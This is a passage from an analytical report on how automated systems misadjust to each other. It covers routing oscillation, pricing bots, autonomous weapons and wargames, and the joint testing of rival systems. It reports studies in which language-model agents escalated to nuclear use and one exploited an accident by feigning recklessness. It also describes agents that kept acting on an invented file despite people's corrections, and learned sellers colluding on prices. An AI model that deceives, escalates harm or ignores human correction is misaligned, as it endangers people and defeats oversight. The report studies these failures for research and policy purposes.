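A simplified version of their example BAD GADGET has three networks, A, B and C, each with a direct link to the destination. A would rather send its traffic through B, B through C, and C through A, but only if the neighbour then uses its own direct link. Otherwise each uses its own. Suppose A settles on its direct link. Then C goes through A, so B can't go through C and uses its direct link, and A would rather go through B. Suppose instead that A settles on going through B. Then B must be using its direct link, so C cannot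 be using its own and must be going through A, which requires A to use its direct link. Both suppositions contradict themselves. In operation the networks chase each other in a circle:

1. A switches to a route through B.
2. B switches to a route through C. This breaks A's route, so A returns to its direct link.
3. C switches to a route through A. This breaks B's route, so B returns to its direct link.
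4. A switches to a route through B. This breaks C's route, so C returns to its direct link, and the networks are back where they were after step 1.

In the theorems on learners, the players' strategies circle because each player keeps adjusting to the other. Here, three fixed preference rankings produce the same motion without any network learning.

When two networks each prefer to send traffic through the other, they are in a form of the game of Chicken. There are two stable assignments of routes, and in each, one network carries the traffic of both. If the networks always switch routes at the same moment, they may never reach either one. Both switch to the route through the other, which makes both routes unavailable, so both return to their direct links and the cycle repeats.

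Routes that never settle do not necessarily harm the networks. In the three-network circle, each network has its favourite route about a third of the time if the steps take equally long, whereas none would ever have it if all three kept to their direct links. They are all worse off only if the switching does enough damage, for example because traffic gets lost while routes change. Griffin and colleagues showed that the protocol allows policy conflicts to cause instability even when no operator makes a mistake, but they did not know whether such conflicts had caused any of the instability that others had observed on the internet.

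They also found a condition that rules it out. A dispute wheel is a circle of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to a route of its own, as in the example. If the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, the protocol always reaches it, and the protocol still reaches a stable assignment after any set of links fails. Networks that all prefer the route through the fewest other networks cannot form a dispute wheel. The condition is stricter than necessary, because some sets of rankings contain a wheel and still settle, but those can be fragile. One of the examples has a single stable assignment that depends on one link, and it shows no problem until that link fails, which leaves BAD GADGET.

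Trouble is hard to detect in advance because operators seldom publish their full policies. Even with the full policies, deciding whether a set of rankings has a stable assignment is NP-complete, which means that no known method is quick on every large case. A common safeguard ignores routes that change too often, but Griffin and colleagues point out that it only slows the oscillation, and it does not tell administrators which policies conflict. They describe an alternative, a set of guidelines that can guarantee stability without any network revealing its policy, provided that every network complies.

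### What carries over from learning agents

These cases make it possible to sort the mechanisms that earlier sections found in learning agents.

| Mechanism | Does it occur without learning? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Yes | The two booksellers |
| Incompatible conventions | Yes | Mathbot and FrescoBot |
| Retaliation after an error | Yes | Two copies of Tit for Tat |
| Endless cycling | Yes, in the systems' actions but not their policies | BAD GADGET |
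| Drift during deployment | No | None |
| Overfitting to a training partner | Only as a designer's assumption about the opponent | Tournament strategies built for an expected field |

Fixed-rule systems also follow conventions, but their designers usually take them from a standard, a style guide or a supplier's default setting, whereas learning systems settle on them by chance during training. Many of the Wikipedia bots that corrected forwarding pages used the same published code and therefore never clashed over how to correct them. Designers of fixed rules thus have a better chance of agreeing without consulting each other, at least where a standard exists and no one gains by departing from it.

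The simulated sellers in the previous section learned by themselves that punishing price cuts kept prices high. A fixed-rule seller punishes a cut only if its owner included a rule to do so, which makes collusion between fixed-rule sellers easier to trace to a person's decision. The rule works in the same way as learned punishment, and an accidental price cut can start a price war between two programs that follow it, just as an accidental defection can set two copies of Tit for Tat retaliating against each other.

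Drift during deployment is the one mechanism that does not occur in fixed-rule systems. Two learners that work well together may later adapt to each other or to third parties, whereas two fixed rules will keep responding to the same inputs in the same way. Their inputs can change a great deal, as the price of the book did from day to day, and an input outside the range the designer had in mind can produce behaviour that no one has seen. But an owner who has understood how a rule turns inputs into actions does not have to work it out again.

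The closest human analogue to overfitting comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. When researchers reran Axelrod's competition in 2005 under similar rules, Tit for Tat came 14th out of 50, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The winner, Adaptive Pavlov, was based on an educated guess about which strategies other people would enter. It played Tit for Tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then used what its designer considered the best reply to that type. Six rounds of Tit for Tat cannot distinguish between strategies that never defect first, so the program did not exploit unconditional cooperators. It won because the designer had correctly guessed that few of them would enter. Against a different set of entrants, the same program might have done poorly.

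A much larger comparison supports this reading. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, both hand-written and trained. Winners of earlier tournaments were no longer among the best once the pool of opponents was large enough, and no strategy did well in every kind of tournament. The researchers suspect that the earlier winners, whether designed by hand or trained, were too narrow because they had met too little variety during development.

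A designer's assumption is easier to find than a trained habit because it is often written in a specification or a code comment, where a reviewer can ask whether a rival will really behave that way. Nobody can read a neural network like this. But written assumptions can look too obvious to question. Bordeebook, for example, apparently assumed that a competitor's price was a fact about the market. Designers of air-defence systems have to make similar assumptions about how an attacking aircraft behaves, and mistakes there have more serious consequences.

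### Owners who retune their rules

Fixed rules rarely stay fixed, because owners look at the results, adjust a threshold and release a new version. Each version is a fixed-rule system, but the program and its owner together form a learning agent that updates every few weeks or months. When two competitors both do this, they are a pair of learners, and the theorems about cycling apply to their sequence of versions.

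In the game of Chicken from the first section, two firms release systems that always press on, and both get 0. At the end of the month, each firm sees from its logs that the other side never yields, and sensibly changes its own rule to "yield". In the second month both yield and get 2. Each firm now sees a rival that always yields, so both change their rules back. Over time each averages 1, half of what a shared coin toss would give. Each release follows a fixed rule, so someone who examined only one release would not find a learning system.

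If the firms hold their reviews at different times, the pair settles at once. The firm that reviews first changes its rule to "yield". The other firm then looks at current behaviour and has no reason to change its own rule, which now earns 3. Each firm therefore has a motive to review second, so they can end up competing over when to review instead of over the bridge.

Axelrod's second tournament was one step of such a process among people. All 63 entrants had received the results of the first, and many had studied what won. Tit for Tat won again, but later designers had even more evidence to work from. One of them built Omega Tit for Tat, which plays Tit for Tat while tracking a measure of deadlock. When the two players are stuck taking turns defecting, the program cooperates and resets the measure. A person who understood the failure derived above designed this fix for it.

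People who retune rules can do things that a reward-driven learner cannot. RussBot's owner saw the reverts, found the forgotten page, removed the outdated instruction and wrote to Cydebot's owner to prevent a repeat. A program that only counted how many of its edits survived might have learned to edit faster instead. But human correction is slow. Mathbot and FrescoBot went on for two and a half years because the waste was too small for anyone to notice, and the booksellers' prices passed a million dollars before either owner looked.

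### Easier to analyse and easier to exploit

Systems with fixed rules are easier to analyse mathematically than systems that learn. If two programs follow deterministic rules, have finite memories and are affected by nothing else, their joint behaviour must eventually repeat. Two programs with 1,000 internal states each have at most a million combined states, so they must return to an earlier one within a million rounds, and a computer can follow every possible start. The Tit for Tat calculation above involved only four combined states. For price rules like those of the booksellers, multiplying two numbers is enough to predict the outcome. No comparable shortcut exists for two neural networks that both keep training.

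The advantage fades as the number of systems grows. Ten programs with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combinations, and the result on routing shows that some questions about fixed rules remain hard even when all the rules are known. The advantage also depends on knowing every system's rule. A firm can analyse its own rule exactly and still be unable to compute the loop gain, because the gain also depends on a competitor's rule.

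The regularity of fixed rules helps opponents as much as analysts. Once Eisen had the two formulas, he could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, and he and the people he told began to think of ways to profit. If a seller's program undercuts every other listing with no lower limit, someone could list a copy for $1, wait for the program to undercut it, and buy the seller's real copy. That would be an attack rather than misadjustment, but both are possible because the programs don't limit their prices.

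Frozen neural networks have this weakness too, as the defeats of KataGo showed, but KataGo's attackers needed a great deal of computing power, whereas Eisen needed a web browser and some patience. Simple strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are similarly easy to identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three well-chosen moves are enough to tell the best-known ones apart. The first of these moves is a defection, and one of the strategies, Grim, never cooperates again after a single defection. A system that probes an unfamiliar rival to learn its rule may therefore start the conflict it was trying to avoid.

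Randomness offers some protection. An opponent who knows that a player forgives one defection in ten cannot tell which one the player will forgive, and gains nothing from knowing the rate as long as it is below one third. Secrecy is the more common defence. Network operators who conceal their routing policies are harder to exploit, but the concealment also prevents them from checking whether their policies and their neighbours' form a dispute wheel.

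## Military systems: accidents, wargames and simulated crises

Armed forces have even more reason than network operators to hide how their systems behave. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that this secrecy, combined with speed, could lead autonomous weapons to start or widen a fight that neither side wants. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets on its own using criteria that people wrote beforehand, so it can be a fixed-rule system.

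### Scharre's argument

Scharre starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. A system is tightly coupled when a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. If the system is also complex, nobody can list all the ways its parts may interact, so given enough time an unforeseen accident becomes almost certain. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began with a leaky seal. Several automatic safety devices acted within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Weapons are complex in the same way. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment, all their onboard computers shut down, a failure that testing had missed.

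Unlike a nuclear plant, a weapon has to work against an enemy who wants it to fail. Rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, for fear of exploitation, so neither can check how its system will interact with the other's. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, adds that experience will not remove this uncertainty, because each side keeps fielding newer systems and lessons from an encounter between two old ones may not apply to their successors.

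The harm from a failure depends on how much a weapon can do before someone corrects it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a friendly radar. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all, and every copy of it would probably have the same flaw.

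No authority can order both sides in a war to stop, so Scharre concludes that armed forces must build their own safeguards. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned of a "flash war", named after the flash crash, in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it.

This could happen even if neither side's rule is faulty. Suppose two rival systems answer every shot with two, which each owner regards as firm deterrence, and one of them fires one shot by mistake. The tenth reply is then 1,024 shots. At five seconds per reply, the exchange reaches that point in less than a minute, whereas at an hour per reply, officers on both sides have ten hours to find out what happened.

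### How far a war resembles a market

Mutual misadjustment is more dangerous in war than in markets for several reasons. The exchange in Chicago could halt E-mini trading for everyone, but a commander can halt only one side's weapons, and may lose them if the enemy keeps firing. Each side therefore wants the other to stop first, much as in the game of Chicken. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades after the crash, but a commander cannot reverse the loss of a ship. Finally, a falling price eventually attracts buyers, who push it back up, whereas an attack tends to provoke retaliation.

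Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trade between two computers takes effect immediately, but ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to reach a target. Trading programs can pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely, while a missile can be fired only once. Trading programs also have permission to trade all day. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries in 2016 had defensive weapons that could fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, but they used them in narrow circumstances, to protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming attacks. Destroying an incoming missile does not give the enemy's systems a new attack to respond to.

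The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes the more pessimistic view that a flash war could erupt even faster than a flash crash, because military systems lack the structured constraints that trading algorithms operate under. That lack of structure makes military systems harder to predict, but it doesn't make ships or other physical forces move faster. The comparison with flash crashes fits best in cyber and electronic warfare, where both attack and defence can run at the speed of software. It would also fit drones that fight at close range without human approval.

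The crash is weak support for a prediction about war because, as Scharre acknowledges, its causes remain in dispute. How often armed forces will create similar conditions depends on which decisions they automate.

### Accidents with air defences and early warning

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March, one battery's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. The battery could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator trusted the software and approved the launch, which killed the Tornado's crew.

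Patriot crews then kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, either not knowing or forgetting that in its current mode this would make it fire. The battery's missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not establish why it had headed for that aircraft.

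These were two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 per cent. They were a very small share of the opportunities for error, since coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. Scharre uses this figure to show why a test result can mislead. A weapon that makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time would still make about 100 mistakes in a million encounters.

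The day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died. This incident comes closest to mutual misadjustment, because the pilot responded sensibly to what looked like a threat, and American forces lost a radar as a result. But one of the parties was a person, and both were on the same side.

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. If Petrov had passed on the warning as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody can know what they would have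 done. They could have telephoned Washington, but Scharre points out that the answer would have been worthless, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it.

None of these accidents is a clear case of two opposing automated systems misadjusting to each other. The Patriots shot down aircraft from their own coalition, and the Soviet system reacted to clouds, with no American system involved. The accidents support Scharre's claim that complex weapons fail in unexpected ways, but they do not test his claim about rivals with hidden algorithms. They are also poor evidence of how rare interactions between rival systems are. Investigators would need to know what both sides' systems did and why to recognise one, and Leys notes that much of the research on existing autonomous weapons is secret.

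### A wargame with thinking machines

In a wargame, players take the roles of commanders or governments and work through an imagined conflict. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues used one to study automated forces at RAND, an American research institute, and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They set it in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the main moves:

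1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
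4. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an unmanned cargo ship was lost.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first loss of life.
6. China fired missiles at the fleets around the islands, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

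One finding in RAND's summary is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But the published account of the moves shows misunderstanding more clearly than it shows the effects of speed. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant. China may have thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft carried little risk, but the attacks led its opponents to sink a crewed submarine. The fully autonomous missile defences, the fastest systems in the account, caused no incident during the exercises.

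China also left many decisions to machines but had people in the line of fire, while Japan and the United States mostly kept decisions with people and put machines at risk. RAND considered China's combination more dangerous, because people might not stop a bad decision in time and the resulting deaths would create pressure to retaliate. But the safer combination left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves, so a state that fears losing the initiative has a reason to choose the more dangerous one.

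Both sides suffered deaths that neither seems to have planned. Whether both did worse than they could have depends on how much China's leaders would have valued the victory they declared. The result also depends on the players. Neither China nor the United States had forces like these in 2020, so the game relied on assumptions about how such machines would behave.

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran another set of crisis games as a randomised trial to see how players dealt with uncertainty about a rival power's use of AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and players still tended to combine several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. This counts against the idea that AI by itself makes leaders reckless. It is little evidence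 about the risk of a flash war, which would arise from how the machines interact after leaders have chosen a strategy.

### Language models as national leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let agents based on five off-the-shelf language models make the decisions in a simulated conflict. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they report that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. This fits the idea that such training restrains models, but one model is too few to establish it.

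*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne's own study tested newer models in much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time and chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to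 all-out nuclear war.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
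|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

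The outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 and Claude reached nuclear use within 19 turns, and Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16. Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have suggested a restraint that did not hold against other opponents. Games between copies of the same model could also escalate, as Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

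The clearest misjudgements came in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of eight games with a fixed final turn. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini forecast a large conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. The forecast was consistent with GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour but did not account for the changed situation.

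Payne also built in accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents, after it had chosen a lower level of escalation. A model could have tried to explain its accident, but some exploited it instead. Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was.

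These rates do not estimate how often such models would start a nuclear war if they advised a real government. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, and some of them encouraged aggression. In one, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser. If the rules count only victory, a side that is about to lose gives up nothing by using nuclear weapons, whereas a real state would have to weigh the deaths of its own people. This scoring makes a mixed-motive crisis look like a zero-sum game.

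The sample is also small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Newer models have since replaced all three and may be more peaceful, as newer models were in Anthropic's server experiment. Still, Payne's study shows that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence that it will show restraint in another setting or against another opponent.

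*AI as Strategist* reports a similar result from a small number of queries to a few models, evidence it describes as anecdotal. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a series of moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

### Reasons to expect less escalation

Automation can also give people more time. A ship that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically is less vulnerable to a surprise attack, so its captain has less reason to strike first. Unmanned forces may also help, because leaders are under less pressure to avenge a drone than a crew. RAND's wargame only partly supports this second point, because China may also have been readier to attack unmanned craft knowing that few people would be killed.

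Machines do not panic, and a frightened officer might have reacted to the 1983 warning differently from Petrov. But fear can also restrain people. Payne suggests that intense fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev end the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they don't feel that fear. Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles, and a program would have checked for this only if a designer had thought to include it.

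Human supervision offers better-documented protection. People did not prevent the first Patriot accident, but Scharre argues that they kept it from becoming a series, because the crews could halt the system once they saw something was wrong. He also describes C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. It automatically sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person must confirm before each shot that the target is really a rocket or shell, so one error does not lead straight to the next.

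This protection weakens when operators approve whatever the software recommends, as the operator did with the Tornado. Human approval also takes time. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles at close range. Crews can set it to fire automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a person's approval. Human approval is therefore hardest to keep in the fastest exchanges, where Scharre's argument is strongest.

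Scharre's later article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) acknowledges that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust and secure systems, but it also describes how pressure to meet a schedule can override those reasons. Under such pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

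The article also explains how two cautious states can both end up worse off. If one automates to react faster, its rival may have to do the same to keep up. Neither gains a lasting advantage, and both end up with less control over a war. The misadjustment in such a race lies in the governments' decisions about what to automate, even if every weapon works as designed.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. The record partly supports this caution, because the documented accidents involved older automation and ordinary human error, and the more dramatic results come from wargames.

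### What games can show about weapons in service

A wargame can reveal a way for a crisis to go wrong that its designers had not considered, but not how likely it is, because the result comes from a few players in one scenario. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against studying deterrence or escalation control with games built to simulate combat, because political and military questions require very different information. An article in War on the Rocks notes that wargames produce data about people. It also points out that there have been no nuclear wars between states, so wargame results about nuclear strategy cannot be checked against real cases.

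Replacing human players with language models makes it easy to repeat a game thousands of times, but repetition only measures more precisely what those models do in that game. Another War on the Rocks article proposes calibrating both the AI players and the games, and running controlled experiments, so that the evidence is more than anecdotal. Even a well-calibrated simulation would mainly inform decisions about language models as advisers or planners.

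Most automated weapons in service, such as the Phalanx, follow written rules and do not reason about reputation or resolve. Engineers can study such a weapon more directly by giving its software simulated radar tracks and recording when it fires. A wargame can help them choose the tracks, for example by showing that an enemy might send a lone destroyer or a swarm of unmanned aircraft for reasons nobody had expected. But the test will omit the enemy's automated responses unless someone knows or guesses the rules behind them.

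A flaw found in advance may still go unfixed. Before the 2003 invasion, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and many exercises had shown that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. The Defense Science Board's investigators later wrote that they remained puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

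## Whether testing rival systems together can reveal the failure

When engineers test a weapon on simulated radar tracks, the simulated enemy does not react to what the weapon does. Commercial tests have the same gap, because a firm seldom has its rival's program to test with. A joint test closes this gap by running different owners' systems against one another, before or during deployment.

If each of the two booksellers had tested its pricing rule against another copy of the book at a fixed price, both rules would have passed. A simulation running both rules together would have shown the prices climbing within a few rounds.

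Joint tests also show how far one system's mistake spreads. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises research that the department commissioned. It describes several agents that shared a file system. One invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The others concluded that a real list had been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people kept telling them that it had never existed. Testing the other agents one at a time, with accurate files, would not have revealed this.

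### Four kinds of joint test

The simplest joint test adapts the cross-play matrix from the experiments with learning agents, using firms' systems in place of training runs. Testers pair every system with every other and record each side's earnings separately, because the total can rise even when one side loses.

Suppose two firms in the game of Chicken each enter two versions of their system, one that yields and one that presses on. The matrix is then the payoff table from the first section, and testers can apply the definition of mutual misadjustment to it. When both systems press on, each firm would have gained by entering its other version, and every other cell is better for both. When one presses on and the other yields, no cell is better for both. But if each firm enters only the version that presses on, the matrix has a single cell, with 0 for each, and testers cannot tell from it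 that a better result was available.

A second kind of test keeps some of the opponents secret. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, is a set of games with more than 80 test scenarios. Developers train their agents in a game however they like. The agents then play alongside a background population they never encountered in training, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. Developers can't tune their agents to the background population as long as it stays secret. Melting Pot scores only the developer's own agents, though, so a tester looking for mutual misadjustment would also have to record how the background agents fared.

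In a shared simulator, several owners run their actual systems in one artificial market or road network. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the Australian summary, recommends starting with few agents and few possible actions, adding more as confidence grows, and injecting faults such as delayed replies, corrupted messages and contradictory results. For example, two copies of Tit for Tat would cooperate throughout a test without faults, and only an injected mistake would show how they get stuck retaliating.

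The last kind is a supervised field trial, in which a system runs against its real rivals under tight limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires trading firms in the European Union to begin this way. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of securities and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. A field trial needs no consent from rivals, because their systems are already in the market.

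A small trial can miss a failure that depends on size. In the simple model of the flash crash, volume grew without limit when the program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume and intermediaries resold each contract eleven times. In a trial with a share of 1 per cent, each minute's volume would add only 0.12 times itself to the next, so volume would settle about 14 per cent above normal and the system would appear safe.

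### How much a clean result proves

One hundred systems form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 groups of three. Testers can rarely run every combination for long, so they need to know what they can conclude from a limited number of runs without a failure.

Let p be the share of encounters that fail in normal use. If the test runs are independent and represent normal use, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

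(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 clean runs testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the systems meet a million times a day, that could still mean about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs.

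The limit applies to the average over all encounters, which can hide a pair that always fails. Suppose one of the 4,950 pairs fails every time and the rest never do. If testers pick a pair at random for each of their 3,000 runs, they have a 55 per cent chance of never picking the bad one. If a million encounters a day were spread evenly over all pairs, about 200 a day would fail, all between the same two owners. To establish the 0.1 per cent limit for each pair separately, testers would need 3,000 × 4,950 runs, or nearly 15 million.

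Repeated testing is easy for two pricing formulas, which a computer can run millions of times in a few seconds. It is much harder for language-model agents. If each run lasts four hours, as in Anthropic's server experiment, 3,000 runs of a single pair take 12,000 hours of running time. Reid and colleagues add that the number of possible situations multiplies as agents join, and that two runs from the same start can end differently. Most existing tests therefore use simplified simulations, which differ widely from actual use.

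Some failures do not appear when only two or three systems are tested together. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few sellers and a great many shopping agents. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all switch to the next seller. A test with one shopping agent and one seller would not reveal this failure, because one customer's switch barely affects the price.

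### Whether cheap tests can replace costly ones

Testing would be much easier if systems from one laboratory could stand in for systems from many. Researchers on zero-shot coordination usually assume they can. They write one program, use it to train several agents from different random seeds, and pair those agents with each other. But they want to know whether agents would coordinate if separate teams had each written their own version of the program.

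Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this assumption on the cooperative memory card game Yokai, using Other-Play, the method that shuffles a game's interchangeable labels during training. They made 22 implementations by changing the type of neural network and details such as the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule and the value placed on future rewards. They trained each implementation eight times, producing 176 policies.

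The researchers discarded the eleven implementations that scored below 5 on average with their own training partners. The table gives the results for the other eleven.

| Pairing of agents | Mean score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different runs | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is 0.04 points. If the two estimates were independent, its confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.33, so the study could have missed a loss of up to about 7 per cent. That would still be much smaller than the losses of 34 to 72 per cent for strangers in laser tag.

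The result is encouraging for developers who want to predict how well their agents will work with other people's versions of the same method. Each training run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor, so the study needed at most about 1,600 hours of computing. Paying 22 teams to write the program independently would have cost far more.

The study by Wolski and colleagues is weaker evidence about rival firms. It covered one game and one method, and both players shared a score. All parties had agreed on the method in advance. One team wrote every version, so no differences could arise from separate teams reading the instructions differently. The researchers also discarded incompetent implementations, which a market does not do.

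Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, argue that pairing agents from one algorithm is not a rigorous test, because the agents may carry implicit knowledge of one another. The Hanabi agents described earlier support this, since they did almost perfectly with agents from other runs of their own method and very badly with a program that followed human conventions. A developer who relied on same-method pairings would have missed that failure. Such pairings are a reasonable test when the other side is known to use the same method, but competing firms seldom know this about each other.

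### Why rivals hold back their systems

A firm that enters a joint test shows others how its system responds, which could help them exploit it. The attackers who beat the Go program KataGo needed little more than this information, since they trained by repeatedly playing a frozen copy. The usual remedy is to have a trusted third party run both systems in a sealed environment and report only whether they harmed each other.

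Even a yes-or-no result reveals information about a rival's pricing. Suppose a testing body multiplies the two booksellers' factors and tells them only whether the product exceeds 1, in which case prices will spiral upwards. Bordeebook knows its own factor is 1.270589, so it can infer from a "yes" that profnath charges more than 1/1.270589, or about 79 per cent, of Bordeebook's price. If Bordeebook may enter again with a different factor, each answer can halve the range in which profnath's factor must lie. Ten answers can narrow a range of 0 to 2 to a width of about 0.002. A sealed test therefore also needs a limit on how often each firm may enter.

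Firms can disclose some facts without revealing the rest. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic certificates that let an agent prove, for example, that its owner has enough money for a purchase without revealing the balance. A seller could similarly prove that its program has a price ceiling while keeping the formula secret. The ceiling would limit how badly two programs could fail together, but the proof would not show whether they work well together.

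Firms also have a reason to misrepresent their systems. In the game of Chicken, a firm wants its rival to expect a system that presses on, so it may enter an aggressive version in the test and hope that the rival then deploys one that yields. The testing body can record a digital fingerprint of each entry and check that the firm deploys the same program. But a firm that enters an aggressive system and must deploy it has committed itself to pressing on, which strengthens its position. If both firms do this, the test correctly predicts a collision, and each firm waits for the other to change its system. They still need a way to decide which one yields, such as a coin toss run by the testing body.

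A test of competing sellers has to measure what customers pay, because two sellers that have learned to keep prices high will do very well if the test measures only their profits. The testing body also has to be careful about what it tells the sellers about each other, since detailed results may help them learn to match each other's prices more closely.

### Results that expire

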